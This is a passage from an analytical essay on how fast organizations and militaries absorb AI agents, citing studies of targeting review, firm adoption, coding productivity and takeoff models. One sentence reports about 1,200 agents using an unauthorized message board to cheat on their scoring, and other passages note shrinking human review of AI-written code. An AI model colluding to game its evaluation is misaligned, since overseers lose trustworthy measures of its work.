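A slower staff without AI might have approved the same strike. Speed would matter if it left people less time to notice an error. In general, reviewers have less time for each target as the number of targets grows. Suppose ten reviewers each work ten hours a day. They can spend an hour on each target if there are 100 a day, six minutes if there are 1,000, and 72 seconds if there are 5,000. To keep the same standard of checking, the military would have to add reviewers as fast as it added targets, and it would lose most of the saving in staff.

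*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, finds that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia rose when the military introduced early Maven tools there in December 2017. It finds no evidence that the tools reduced the harm. The military keeps secret which strikes used them, so the timing alone can't show that Maven caused the increase. The investigation also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven quickly detected a vehicle that people had missed, but this did not establish who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, while the US military rejected the claim that they were civilians.

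Haste also endangers the side that hurries. In the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy. In Vietnam, marines had to rely on a new rifle that often failed. The Switchblade drone reached soldiers fairly quickly, but it performed poorly in Ukraine because, after limited early testing, it was not ready for Russian jamming.

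Sometimes rushing doesn't even save time. The Pentagon ordered the THAAD missile defense system in 1992 and began tests in 1995. Tests failed for years, which the manufacturer blamed partly on rushed development, and the first system entered service only in 2008. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%. Steckler fears that the cut will eventually slow the use of AI, because soldiers avoid equipment they don't trust.

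### What practitioners say holds back deployment

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology between April and July 2026. Eighty-seven percent worked or had worked for the US government. In answers to open questions about what would help or hinder the military's use of AI, respondents mentioned people most often. They wanted a workforce that understands what AI can and can't do, and saw a shortage of technical experts inside government.

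Many respondents also cited the military's data, which is held in separate systems that can't exchange it and is classified at different levels. Slow procurement came up in roughly a quarter of the answers about constraints. Others blamed the culture behind it, and one of them wrote that tolerance for failed programs is "almost zero".

These answers fit Steckler's account, and they come from many more people. But the researchers found respondents through professional networks, so people who already worry about AI policy are probably overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the survey. The survey is also not fully independent of Steckler's paper, because Jack Shanahan, a retired general whom Steckler quotes several times, co-wrote the survey's foreword. People who work in a bureaucracy may also notice its faults more readily than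 the technology's faults.

Some respondents did blame the technology, calling current language models unreliable. One wrote that the models "fail drastically" in national security work. The military would be right to wait on tasks where the models fail. Several others thought the government couldn't identify those tasks because it had too little capacity to test AI systems itself and had to rely on what the companies said.

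The practitioners want to keep some delays. Sixty-two percent put AI that speeds up operations beyond human command among their top three military concerns, and 56% wanted a ban on lethal autonomous action without human authorization. Ninety-six percent said that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. If the armed forces keep to these limits, people will still do some tasks even after AI can do them. The resulting gap between capability and use would be deliberate, though it would look like an absorption lag in the statistics.

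*Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025) suggests how long the shortage of people might last. It proposes placing AI engineers in ordinary units to watch the daily work and build tools for it, under a senior leader serving six to ten years. The Air Force could create these posts at once, but the engineers would still need time to learn how a fighter squadron works.

### Which delays give way

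Pressure works best on delays caused by waiting for permission. Ukraine could cut testing to weeks because its officials decided to accept more risk, and a frightened legislature can pass a budget in days. But no decision can produce an experienced pilot or a missing motor overnight. Money and urgency help train more pilots at once, though they do much less to shorten each pilot's training.

Pressure should therefore speed up the deployment of software agents more than that of drones, because more of the delay with agents comes from waiting for permission. Agents need no factories, and an army can copy a finished agent to every unit, but it would still have to clean up its data and train people to judge the agent's work. Steckler argues that an army has to make such preparations before a war, because it may not have time once the war starts. An army that had prepared could hand over a great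 deal of work to agents within weeks of a crisis. Without that preparation, it would have to either wait or use agents it could not check.

Comparing US commands that had the same version of Maven but different amounts of fighting to do could provide better evidence. If the command that ran the war with Iran reorganized its staff much sooner than commands at peace, pressure was probably the reason. The number of people in each targeting cell and the time they spend on each target would measure reorganization better than the number of users. It would also help to know whether the new arrangements last once the fighting ends.

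The case of Ukraine could help measure the delay. If Ukraine starts training fewer drone pilots while flying more drones, autonomy has probably become good enough for combat. The number of years before the US armed forces make the same change would then indicate how much longer absorption takes without a threat to national survival.

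## Whether the organization or the agent is the limit in firms

Few firms are under as much pressure as Ukraine's army, but firms can be compared in a way that armies can't, because thousands of them buy the same AI models and get each new version in the same week, while their own procedures change much more slowly. If work speeds up across all these firms soon after a release, the old model was probably the limit.

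Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limit is how firms organize their work. Patel thinks agents would already do far more if they could learn a job as a new employee does. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Situation | If the organization is the limit | If the agent is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A better model comes out | Little changes at first | Use and output jump in most firms at once |
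| A firm has had AI for longer | Its gains grow as it reorganizes | Its gains depend mostly on the current model |
| The firm is small or new | It gains most, because it has least to reorganize | It gains about as much as others doing the same work |
| A firm redesigns its work but keeps the same model | Its gains are large | Its gains are small |

These predictions partly overlap. A jump after a release doesn't prove that firms were already prepared, because the better agent may have needed less reorganization. And a small firm may have no one to set up an agent, even if its staff wouldn't object to one.

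### Use rose in many firms at the same time

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied organizations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's centrally managed workplace product, between January 2024 and March 2026. The researchers all work for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors. They measured use by the number of tokens the product generated, which grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025, use grew about fourfold, so roughly half of the total growth came from existing customers.

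Use began growing faster in early 2026, at the same time in firms that had adopted in different quarters. This suggests a cause outside the firms, such as a better model or a change to the product. If firms were slowly learning to use the product, the timing should have depended on when each one started. But longer answers also use more tokens, so useful work may have grown less than token counts did. Nearly all the growth came from chat, which requires very little reorganization, rather than from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

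The evidence on firm size is mixed. Among public companies in the United States, the median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter 424. Census and McKinsey surveys also find more AI use in large firms than in small ones. But among the adopters that Chatterji and colleagues studied, larger firms used ChatGPT less per employee. Small firms therefore don't adopt sooner, though they might be expected to if reorganization were the only obstacle, but they may use the tool more per employee once they have it. The public-company figures reveal little about very small businesses, since even the smaller public companies have hundreds of employees. Some companies counted as non-adopters may also be using another company's AI.

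Adopters had also invested more in research, software and administration per employee by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Administrative spending includes management and training, so this fits the idea that firms need organizational capital to take up AI. But when the researchers left out technology firms and other research-heavy sectors, the link with administrative spending was half as strong and no longer statistically significant. Part of the link may exist because technology firms have more work that suits a chatbot.

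Inside the firms, early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user, and managers and executives sent fewer. The people with the authority to redesign the work are therefore among the lighter users, although message counts can't show who uses the tool for the most important decisions.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged per person. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the product. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

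The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The order itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and by more among those who used it more. He and his coauthors compared each developer with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same month, and estimate that using AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and AI may have caused some, all or none of it.

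Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44% in the company's repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated gain was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The developers had the same tools, employer and target in both.

This looks like the old factories that kept their line shafts because they still worked. But the limit could also be the agents, which may struggle to understand a program that has been growing since 2012. The newer code also uses different programming languages. The comparison shows that old systems slow things down, but not whether the company would do better to rebuild them or wait for a better agent.

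The company's experience with code review is more informative. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company let AI do much of the checking instead of waiting for its reviewers to catch up. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

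So a human bottleneck that might have lasted for years ended within months, once managers allowed it and a tool could take over. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That is only weak evidence that the code stayed good, since the share doesn't measure security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that people who must approve everything will stop looking closely.

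Something similar may be happening at organizations that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public code of 224 of them. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removes that gap. But among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

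### Where the gain is lost between code and release

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software for customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, to trace the gain through successive stages of production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with another who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier.

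The study covered autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which take a task and produce a finished pull request. With all three, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) but only 30% more releases.

Those two numbers, which people often quote together, don't cover the same tools. Autonomous agents can't publish a release, so the 30% reflects only autocomplete and interactive agents. The matching figure for commits is about 140%. Most of the gain still disappears on the way to release, as the separate effects of the two tools show:

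| Stage | Increase from autocomplete | Further increase from interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The steepest drop is between lines of code and files. Some of it may not be a real loss, because agents tend to write longer code for the same job. Later in the process, people still have to decide what to build, test it, review it and prepare it for users. The count of releases may also miss some progress, because a team that publishes an update every month can put twice as much into it without publishing more often.

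Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If everything equals 1 before AI arrives, the version that best fits autocomplete is

output = (0.75 × input⁻³ + 0.25 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponents reflect an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for extra human effort. If the supply of code becomes infinite and human effort stays at 1, the first term vanishes and output at the next stage is 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, an increase of only 59%. Applying the formula at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases gives a maximum increase in releases of about 9%.

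Autocomplete had about that effect on releases. Interactive agents exceeded the limit, raising the number of files by 187% and releases by 20%, because they also took over some of the later work that the formula leaves to people. This supports the view that better agents can remove human bottlenecks, although a 20% increase is still small. Releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or Codex. Different kinds of developers chose these tools, so the tools may not explain the difference.

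The GitHub data are also the closest thing to a test of very small organizations, because they come from public projects where many contributors are occasional volunteers. Someone working alone on a hobby project doesn't need a budget, a legal review or a manager's consent. Much of the gain still disappeared before release, so company bureaucracy can't be the whole reason. Even a firm of one or two people has to test its product and decide when it is good enough.

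Getting people to use the software is harder still. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the new apps together got no more use in their first three months than earlier groups had. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The extra apps may have been worse, or people may not have had time to find and try them. If time is the problem, better agents or better-organized developers would not help much.

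### Whether better models made the difference

The two studies of coding seem to disagree about what made developers more productive over time. Demirer and colleagues studied people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their productivity gains declined and then held steady under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025. People who had adopted GitHub's autocomplete in 2022 showed no such rise, and the model behind that tool didn't change during the period. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than practice, explain most of the growth.

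He and colleagues found that gains grew with a developer's accumulated use of AI. AI users did not clearly gain more than colleagues who didn't use AI after the release of any of three new Claude models, including Opus 4.5. This looks like evidence that the limit is the organization, or at least the time people need to learn.

But both results are shaky. Demirer and colleagues observed Opus 4.5 for only about four weeks. He and colleagues had few non-users left for comparison, only 36 after the last release. Their method also can't detect a benefit that reached everyone in the same month, such as one from AI tools missing from the company's usage records. And productive developers accumulate more AI-written code, which may explain some of the apparent benefit of practice.

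The timing of the increases in AI use and output suggests that better models contributed to them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labeled as AI-written rose fastest after Opus 4.5. Output then rose for everybody in early 2026, when ChatGPT use also sped up across firms. Demirer and colleagues also cite research showing that users of Cursor, another coding tool, sent 44% more messages to its agents each week after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. These data come from different companies and products, so one firm's reorganization can't explain them all. A change in fashion across firms could, though, because by January many managers had heard that coding agents worked and might have encouraged their use even if the models had improved only a little.

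Better models didn't help everybody equally, though. At the company He and colleagues studied, the heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output after adopting, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing, although all of them could use the same tools. Perhaps a new model raises what developers could achieve, while their habits and the kind of work they do determine how much of it they achieve.

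### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

People who think organizations are the limit often cite the claim in MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI, despite $30–40 billion in investment. Costa uses the figure to argue that the real barrier is deployment rather than the models.

The accounts define failure differently. NANDA's headline is about organizations that get no return. PPC Land describes organizations with no *measurable* effect on profit and loss, but a company can benefit from a tool without being able to find the benefit in its accounts. Fortune (2025), whose article spread the claim widely, wrote that about 5% of pilot *programs* achieved "rapid revenue acceleration". A pilot that cut the cost of handling insurance claims by a fifth would fail that test, though it would be a success by most standards. The result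 also depends on whether organizations or pilots are counted. If one of a company's twenty pilots succeeded, the company would count as a success in a tally of organizations but would add nineteen failures to a tally of pilots.

The sample is also small, and accounts of it differ. According to Virtualization Review (2025), the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, held 52 interviews with representatives of organizations, and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. Fortune reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. If the 95% came from interviews with 52 organizations, the successful 5% would be two or three of them. None of these groups is a random sample of companies.

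The research took place between January and June 2025, so it doesn't cover the agents of 2026. If the productivity J-curve is right, companies still reorganizing their work would also show no gain yet.

Even if the number were sound, it wouldn't show that organizations are the problem. NANDA's own explanation is a "learning gap". According to PPC Land, most of the systems didn't retain feedback or adapt to their context. This is close to Patel's complaint that agents can't learn on the job, and it is at least partly a limit of the technology. NANDA has an interest in this diagnosis too, since it develops infrastructure for agents that learn and work together. THE Journal's *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025) reports that individuals often succeeded with flexible tools while their companies' official projects stalled. An employee can limit a tool to the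 tasks where it helps, whereas a company project has to work for everyone.

Costa tries to explain the 95% with six barriers that a project must pass, from choosing a model to producing measurable value. If 61% of projects pass each barrier, about 5% pass all six. But Costa's rates are illustrative, and one can always choose six rates that multiply to 5%, so the match isn't evidence that these are the right barriers. Even if the leading models are now as interchangeable as Costa thinks, next year's models might succeed where all of this year's fail. He accepts that the quality of the model may matter more for very small organizations, which have simpler data and fewer rules.

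### What agents can do without an organization in the way

Giving agents real work with almost no organization around it can separate the explanations. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) does this with projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The client has already defined the job and collected the files, and reviewers judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's.

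In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. So when NANDA collected its data in early 2025, agents could do hardly any of this work, however well organized the customer was. Companies that gave up on agents for such projects then were probably right.

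An invented example shows how the use of agents could then jump. A company pays a freelancer $600 for a project. Trying an agent first costs $20, and checking its work costs another $100. If the agent fails, the company still has to pay the freelancer.

| Agent's success rate | Average cost per project | Compared with the freelancer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $705 | $105 more |
| 21% | $594 | $6 less |
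| 41.3% | $472 | $128 less |

At these prices, the agent becomes worth trying once it succeeds 20% of the time. A company could ignore several years of progress and then, within a few months, have a good reason to try it. If companies keep buying the same kinds of projects from freelancers at the same rate through 2027 despite savings like these, slow organizations would become the better explanation for low adoption.

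Inconsistent agents also need more checking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question, the average fell to 86%. Some model had already got each question wrong before it was chosen for the exam, so the failure rate on ordinary easy work should be lower. Still, an insurer can't safely remove a human check after one good trial. In a survey, keeping that check would look like institutional delay, even though the reason was the agent's inconsistency.

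Agents may also lack abilities that only matter inside an organization. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, distinguish technical difficulty from organizational difficulty. A task is technically difficult if it is hard even when you have the information, the goal and the authority to act. It is organizationally difficult if you first have to get those from other people. In their example, a human resources employee has to work out the official start dates of staff after a merger. The arithmetic is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees. Some of these sources contradict each other, and some of the information may be confidential.

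A review of 522 prominent AI benchmarks found that only 118, or 23%, were presented as covering any of six organizational features of work, such as divided authority or scattered information. The benchmarks usually represent authority as a written policy and scattered information as documents that disagree. Hardly any involve working with colleagues. A company may therefore learn little from a high score about how an agent would perform when a supervisor doesn't answer emails.

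This lets both sides explain the same failure. If the agent can't find out who is allowed to approve the start dates, we might blame the company for leaving that unclear. But a competent new employee would find out by asking around, so we might equally blame the agent. Barres and colleagues don't settle whether the company or the agent is more often at fault, because they counted what benchmarks cover and did not test agents on organizational tasks. Agents seem able to coordinate with one another. Barres and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to try to cheat on how they were scored. Working with people who have their own interests may be harder. Two members of the team work at Mercor, which would benefit if AI developers wanted new tests of that ability.

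### What happens when firms redesign the work

Companies mostly blame their own organizations. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) draws on interviews with executives at four companies that had ranked highly for their use of agents. Salesforce started with hundreds of agents and cut them to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, who oversees the company's use of its own products. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents, then decided to look at whole business processes instead.

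Managers at the mining company Freeport-McMoRan started more narrowly, by looking for work that came in large volumes, took a lot of manual effort and relied on data that agents could handle. One result was an agent-based process for sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. In six months the company used it for about $500 million in invoices for one line of products. Lazzaro reports significant savings but gives no figure. The company plans to extend the process to other products.

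Freeport-McMoRan's method shows how much a company can gain by choosing the right work, but it doesn't show that organization matters more than the model, since the company chose work that the agents were already good at. The agents also improved while Salesforce and Kyndryl were changing their approach, so nobody can tell how the new approach would have worked with the old models. A magazine picked all three cases because they were successes, and Salesforce sells the kind of agents it was describing.

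Harvard Business School and Microsoft convened a similar discussion with a dozen large organizations. HBS AI Institute's *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing* summarizes the resulting article, which argues that model quality is "rarely" the main obstacle. The article instead blames what it calls process debt, the inconsistent procedures that build up over the years. One professional services firm, active in more than 170 countries, had dozens of regional versions of the "same" process, so an agent that works in one office might well fail in the next. The article recommends asking whether a process would exist if the company were starting today. One of its three authors is a marketing chief at Microsoft, which sells AI to such companies and therefore has a commercial interest in not blaming the product.

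At least one study has estimated what reorganizing could achieve without a better model. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes a study of bank employees in which AI helped most where workers had the most room to improve and where tasks were not too rigid. The workers with the most room to improve often weren't the ones doing the less rigid tasks. In a simulation, moving workers to the tasks where AI helped them most raised total output by more than 7%. This gain is useful but small compared with the changes that He and colleagues measured in coding. However, the simulation changed only who did which task, and a bank that redesigned the tasks might gain more.

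People who are supposed to use AI give both kinds of reason for not doing so. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen et al., 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who worked in or closely with medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. Many complained about the tools, for example that they invented facts or did work no better than an intern's. Others worried about what would happen to them if something went wrong. One said that an algorithm's mistakes are harder to explain than a person's. A better model would help with the complaints about the tools, but it would help with the worry about blame only if responsibility also shifted to someone else or mistakes became so rare that people stopped worrying.

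### An experiment that could separate the two

The evidence is strongest for coding, where better agents probably increased the amount of code more than reorganization did. The remaining human work limited how much of that code reached users, though some of that work proved easy to give up, as the change in code review shows. For claims handling, accounting and most other office work, the available studies are too few, or separate the two explanations too poorly, to show which matters more.

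An experiment could vary the model and the organization separately. Suppose an insurer with 80 claims offices randomly gives 40 of them the newest model and leaves the others with last year's. Within each group, half the offices keep their old process, and half redesign it so that an agent can settle simple claims from start to finish. After a year, the insurer compares how many claims each office settled correctly and how long customers waited.

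If the agent is the limit, the newest model should help even in offices that changed nothing else, and redesigning the work should add little. If the organization is the limit, offices that redesigned their work should do much better even with last year's model. Or only the offices that made both changes may improve much, in which case neither is the only limit and the insurer would waste money by making just one of the changes.

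Testing whether small firms have an advantage would also require several small insurers to take part. Few companies will want to keep half their offices on an old model for a year, and those offices would struggle to avoid copying a neighbor's better process. But a large company that has to introduce a new model gradually anyway, because of security checks or cost, could choose the order of offices by lottery at little extra expense.

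Payment records would allow an easier but weaker test. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses bank transactions to track what small firms paid for AI services from 2019 through 2025. If researchers extended such records through 2026 and added large firms, they could see whether spending jumped in both groups after major model releases or whether large firms responded later. A delay of a few months among large firms would suggest that approvals and contracts were slowing them down, while a delay of several years would be much better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Payments alone wouldn't show whether a firm had handed work over to the agents it was paying for.

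## When slow absorption makes the transition gradual and when it makes it abrupt

If large firms need years to absorb agents, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the delay, but the transition could still be abrupt. The three views also differ on what happens to the agent capabilities that organizations leave unused. If organizations adopt them at a steady pace, slow absorption spreads the change over decades. But unused capabilities build up while organizations wait, and if something suddenly removes the obstacles, many of them could come into use within a year or two.

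### A small model of ability and use

Let *C* be the share of all tasks that agents could do, and *A* the share that organizations use them for. The difference between them is the deployment overhang. Suppose that organizations close it at this rate:

yearly change in *A* = (*C* − *A*) / *T*

The absorption time, *T*, is the average number of years between agents becoming able to do a task and an organization handing it to them. If the overhang is 15 percentage points and *T* is ten years, use grows by 1.5 points a year.

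Now suppose *C* rises evenly from 20% to 100% over three years, Davidson's middle estimate for the capabilities takeoff, and *A* starts at 5%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *C*, *A* or *T* for a whole economy.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks agents could do | 20% | 47% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Tasks they are used for, if *T* is 2 | 5% | 17% | 34% | 55% | 73% |
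| The same, if *T* stays at 10 | 5% | 8% | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| The same, if *T* falls from 10 to 1 after year 3 | 5% | 8% | 13% | 20% | 70% |

If the absorption time stays at ten years, an abrupt capabilities takeoff has a gradual impact. Agents can do every task after three years, but it takes organizations until the eighth year to use them for half of all tasks, and until about the thirty-first to use them for 95%.

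The last row matches the other case for the first three years, so a survey at the end of the third year would not distinguish them. Because of the long delay, most of the change then happens in the fourth year, when organizations hand over half of all tasks. By the end of that year, use is almost as high as if the absorption time had been two years all along. With a two-year absorption time from the start, however, use changes by no more than 21 points in any single year.

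A realistic absorption time is hard to estimate. One of about three and a half years would fit Davidson's guess that AI use takes ten years to grow from 20% to over 95% of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that coding assistants became widespread among developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches doctors in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. The coding and medical figures describe single tools, and reorganizing a whole hospital around agents would presumably take longer.

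### When the overhang can't build up

The model assumes that doubling the overhang doubles the speed at which organizations hand over tasks. This is plausible if a bigger overhang means more money to gain. But perhaps organizations can only reorganize so much work each year, because the same few managers, lawyers and regulators have to approve everything. If organizations can hand over at most 5% of all tasks a year, a larger overhang means more tasks waiting for approval but no faster handover. Use of AI agents would then jump only if something removed the need for those people's approval.

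The model also assumes that agents can improve without anyone using them. Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that they expect the pace of deployment to limit progress, as it did with self-driving cars. Suppose agents can therefore never get more than 15 points ahead of their use. With an absorption time of ten years, use would reach only 9.5% after three years. If the absorption time then fell to one year, use would grow by 15 points a year instead of jumping by 50. This limit seems more likely for surgery or driving than for office work, where developers can train agents on past cases.

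For the whole economy to change abruptly, absorption times also have to fall in many industries at about the same time. If ten equally large industries each switch to agents within a year, but one after another, the economy changes over a decade. The change would still be abrupt for workers within each industry, such as insurance claims handlers.

### What could shorten the absorption time suddenly

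Of the things that could shorten the delay, better agents are the most likely to affect many industries at once, because customers everywhere get a new model in the same week. Agents' help with integration might shorten the delay only gradually, as in the hypothetical project that they cut from two years to thirteen months. A sudden fall would require agents to cross some threshold, such as being able to work with an insurer's old records as they are. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that present judgements about what it can't do will stop mattering. Sarma and colleagues report a similar argument, that the spread of past technologies is a poor guide to systems that can solve their own deployment problems. They add that this argument may be hard to test before such systems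 exist.

Even a very capable agent would need someone's permission. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, pointed out in a 2021 exchange with Christiano that an AI able to build self-driving cars can't put them on the road unless it can also influence officials. He considers manipulating people the most dangerous skill to give an AI, so a developer that takes safety seriously might accept a longer delay rather than give its AI that skill.

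New firms can produce an abrupt change without any firm speeding up. A newcomer that doubled its market share every year would take eight years to grow from 0.1% to a quarter of its market, then only two more to take nearly all of it. About three quarters of the change would come in those last two years.

War can quickly remove delays caused by waiting for permission, as it did with military testing in Ukraine. But this would happen first for armies and their suppliers. The effect on hospitals or insurers would depend on how far a government extended its emergency powers.

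AI laboratories could also cause a jump if they first kept their best models for research and later sold them. Davidson suggested that they would turn to selling once further research brought smaller gains, and that AI's impact could then grow extremely fast. This could happen even if customers' absorption time stayed the same. For example, if the agents on sale can do 40% of tasks, customers use them for 30%, and the absorption time is two years, use grows by 5 percentage points a year. If laboratories then release agents that can do every task, use grows by 35 points a year at first. Laboratories could run many of those agents on chips they no longer need for experiments.

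Some firms may also be slow to deploy AI because it is improving so fast. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait for a better version. In an invented example, connecting agents to an insurer's claims system costs $10 million, but today's agents would save only $8 million over three years. Without another rebuild, the system would capture only a fifth of any later improvement.

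| Savings from the next agents, over the following three years | Net gain from deploying now | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $6.2 million | Nothing, since deploying would lose money |
| $24 million | $9.2 million | $14 million |

Faster progress makes the agents more valuable but gives the insurer a reason to wait. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox". A more modular system would weaken the paradox because the insurer could easily swap in a new model. If the system captured four fifths of the improvement, deploying now would be better in both cases.

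Firms that are waiting for the same reason may all stop waiting at the same time, once progress slows. Those that ran pilots would have learned enough to move quickly. But Tewari's model covers one firm at two dates, so it doesn't show whether firms would move together. It also leaves out competition, which could make firms lose much more by waiting.

### The "sonic boom" argument

The effects of weak AI normally arrive before those of strong AI. If AI improves faster than organizations can reorganize, both may arrive almost together. A sonic boom forms in a similar way. An aircraft flying slower than sound sends pressure waves ahead of it, but at the speed of sound the waves can't get ahead, so they build up and arrive together.

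Davidson makes a closely related argument about partial automation. Giving a presentation involves finding articles, planning the talk, writing it and checking for errors. If an AI can write the talk but not plan it, somebody has to do the extra work of putting a plan into a form the AI can use. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes how a firm saves on wages when it gives each worker a narrower set of tasks, but then has to coordinate more people. An agent that takes over one step in the middle of a job could also add coordination work.

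Companies normally solve this by reorganizing the work, which Davidson says typically takes decades. If AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them in a few years, companies won't have time to reorganize. They would make little use of AI until it could do nearly a whole job. Because most jobs involve many of the same skills, AI would reach that point in many jobs at about the same time.

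Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with an example of 100 basic tasks. Each job requires 90 of them, and a company can't use AI in a job until AI can do 80 of those 90. AI learns the 100 tasks one at a time, in random order. On average, a company can start using AI in a job once AI has learned about 89 tasks. For nine jobs in ten, AI can do the whole job only after learning the hundredth task. If AI learned 20 tasks a year, the typical job would involve no AI for almost four and a half years and then become fully automatable within seven months.

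The argument also affects how long the capabilities takeoff lasts, because Davidson counts a task as "readily" automatable only if an organization that made it a priority could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. If those changes are slow or unprofitable, the 20% mark comes later and closer to the 100% mark. Davidson's best guess was that reaching 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective training computation (which counts better algorithms as extra computation) as reaching 20%, though he would not have been surprised by a factor of ten or of 100 million. If effective computation tripled every year, a factor of 10,000 would take more than eight years, but a factor of ten only about two. The difficulty of partial automation is a reason to expect a smaller factor.

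In the example with 100 tasks, the transition is abrupt mostly because AI must do 80 of the 90 before companies can use it. If companies could reorganize enough to use an AI that did only 45, they would start after it had learned about 50 tasks, and would use it partially for two and a half years before full automation.

Programming is the best test so far, and the results are mixed. Agents took over much of the coding before they could do the whole job, and the company that ordered its engineers to double their output changed how it reviewed code within months. Partial automation therefore doesn't always require decades of reorganization. But most of the extra code that Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured never led to extra releases, which fits Davidson's argument. Programming is also unusually easy to divide, because developers already split their work into small changes that someone else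 can check.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) tested whether AI's abilities jump abruptly on narrow groups of tasks (crashing waves) or improve steadily on many tasks at once (rising tides). Experienced workers evaluated AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, giving over 60,000 evaluations in total, and the results mostly showed rising tides. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates on most text-based tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, though only at the lowest acceptable quality.

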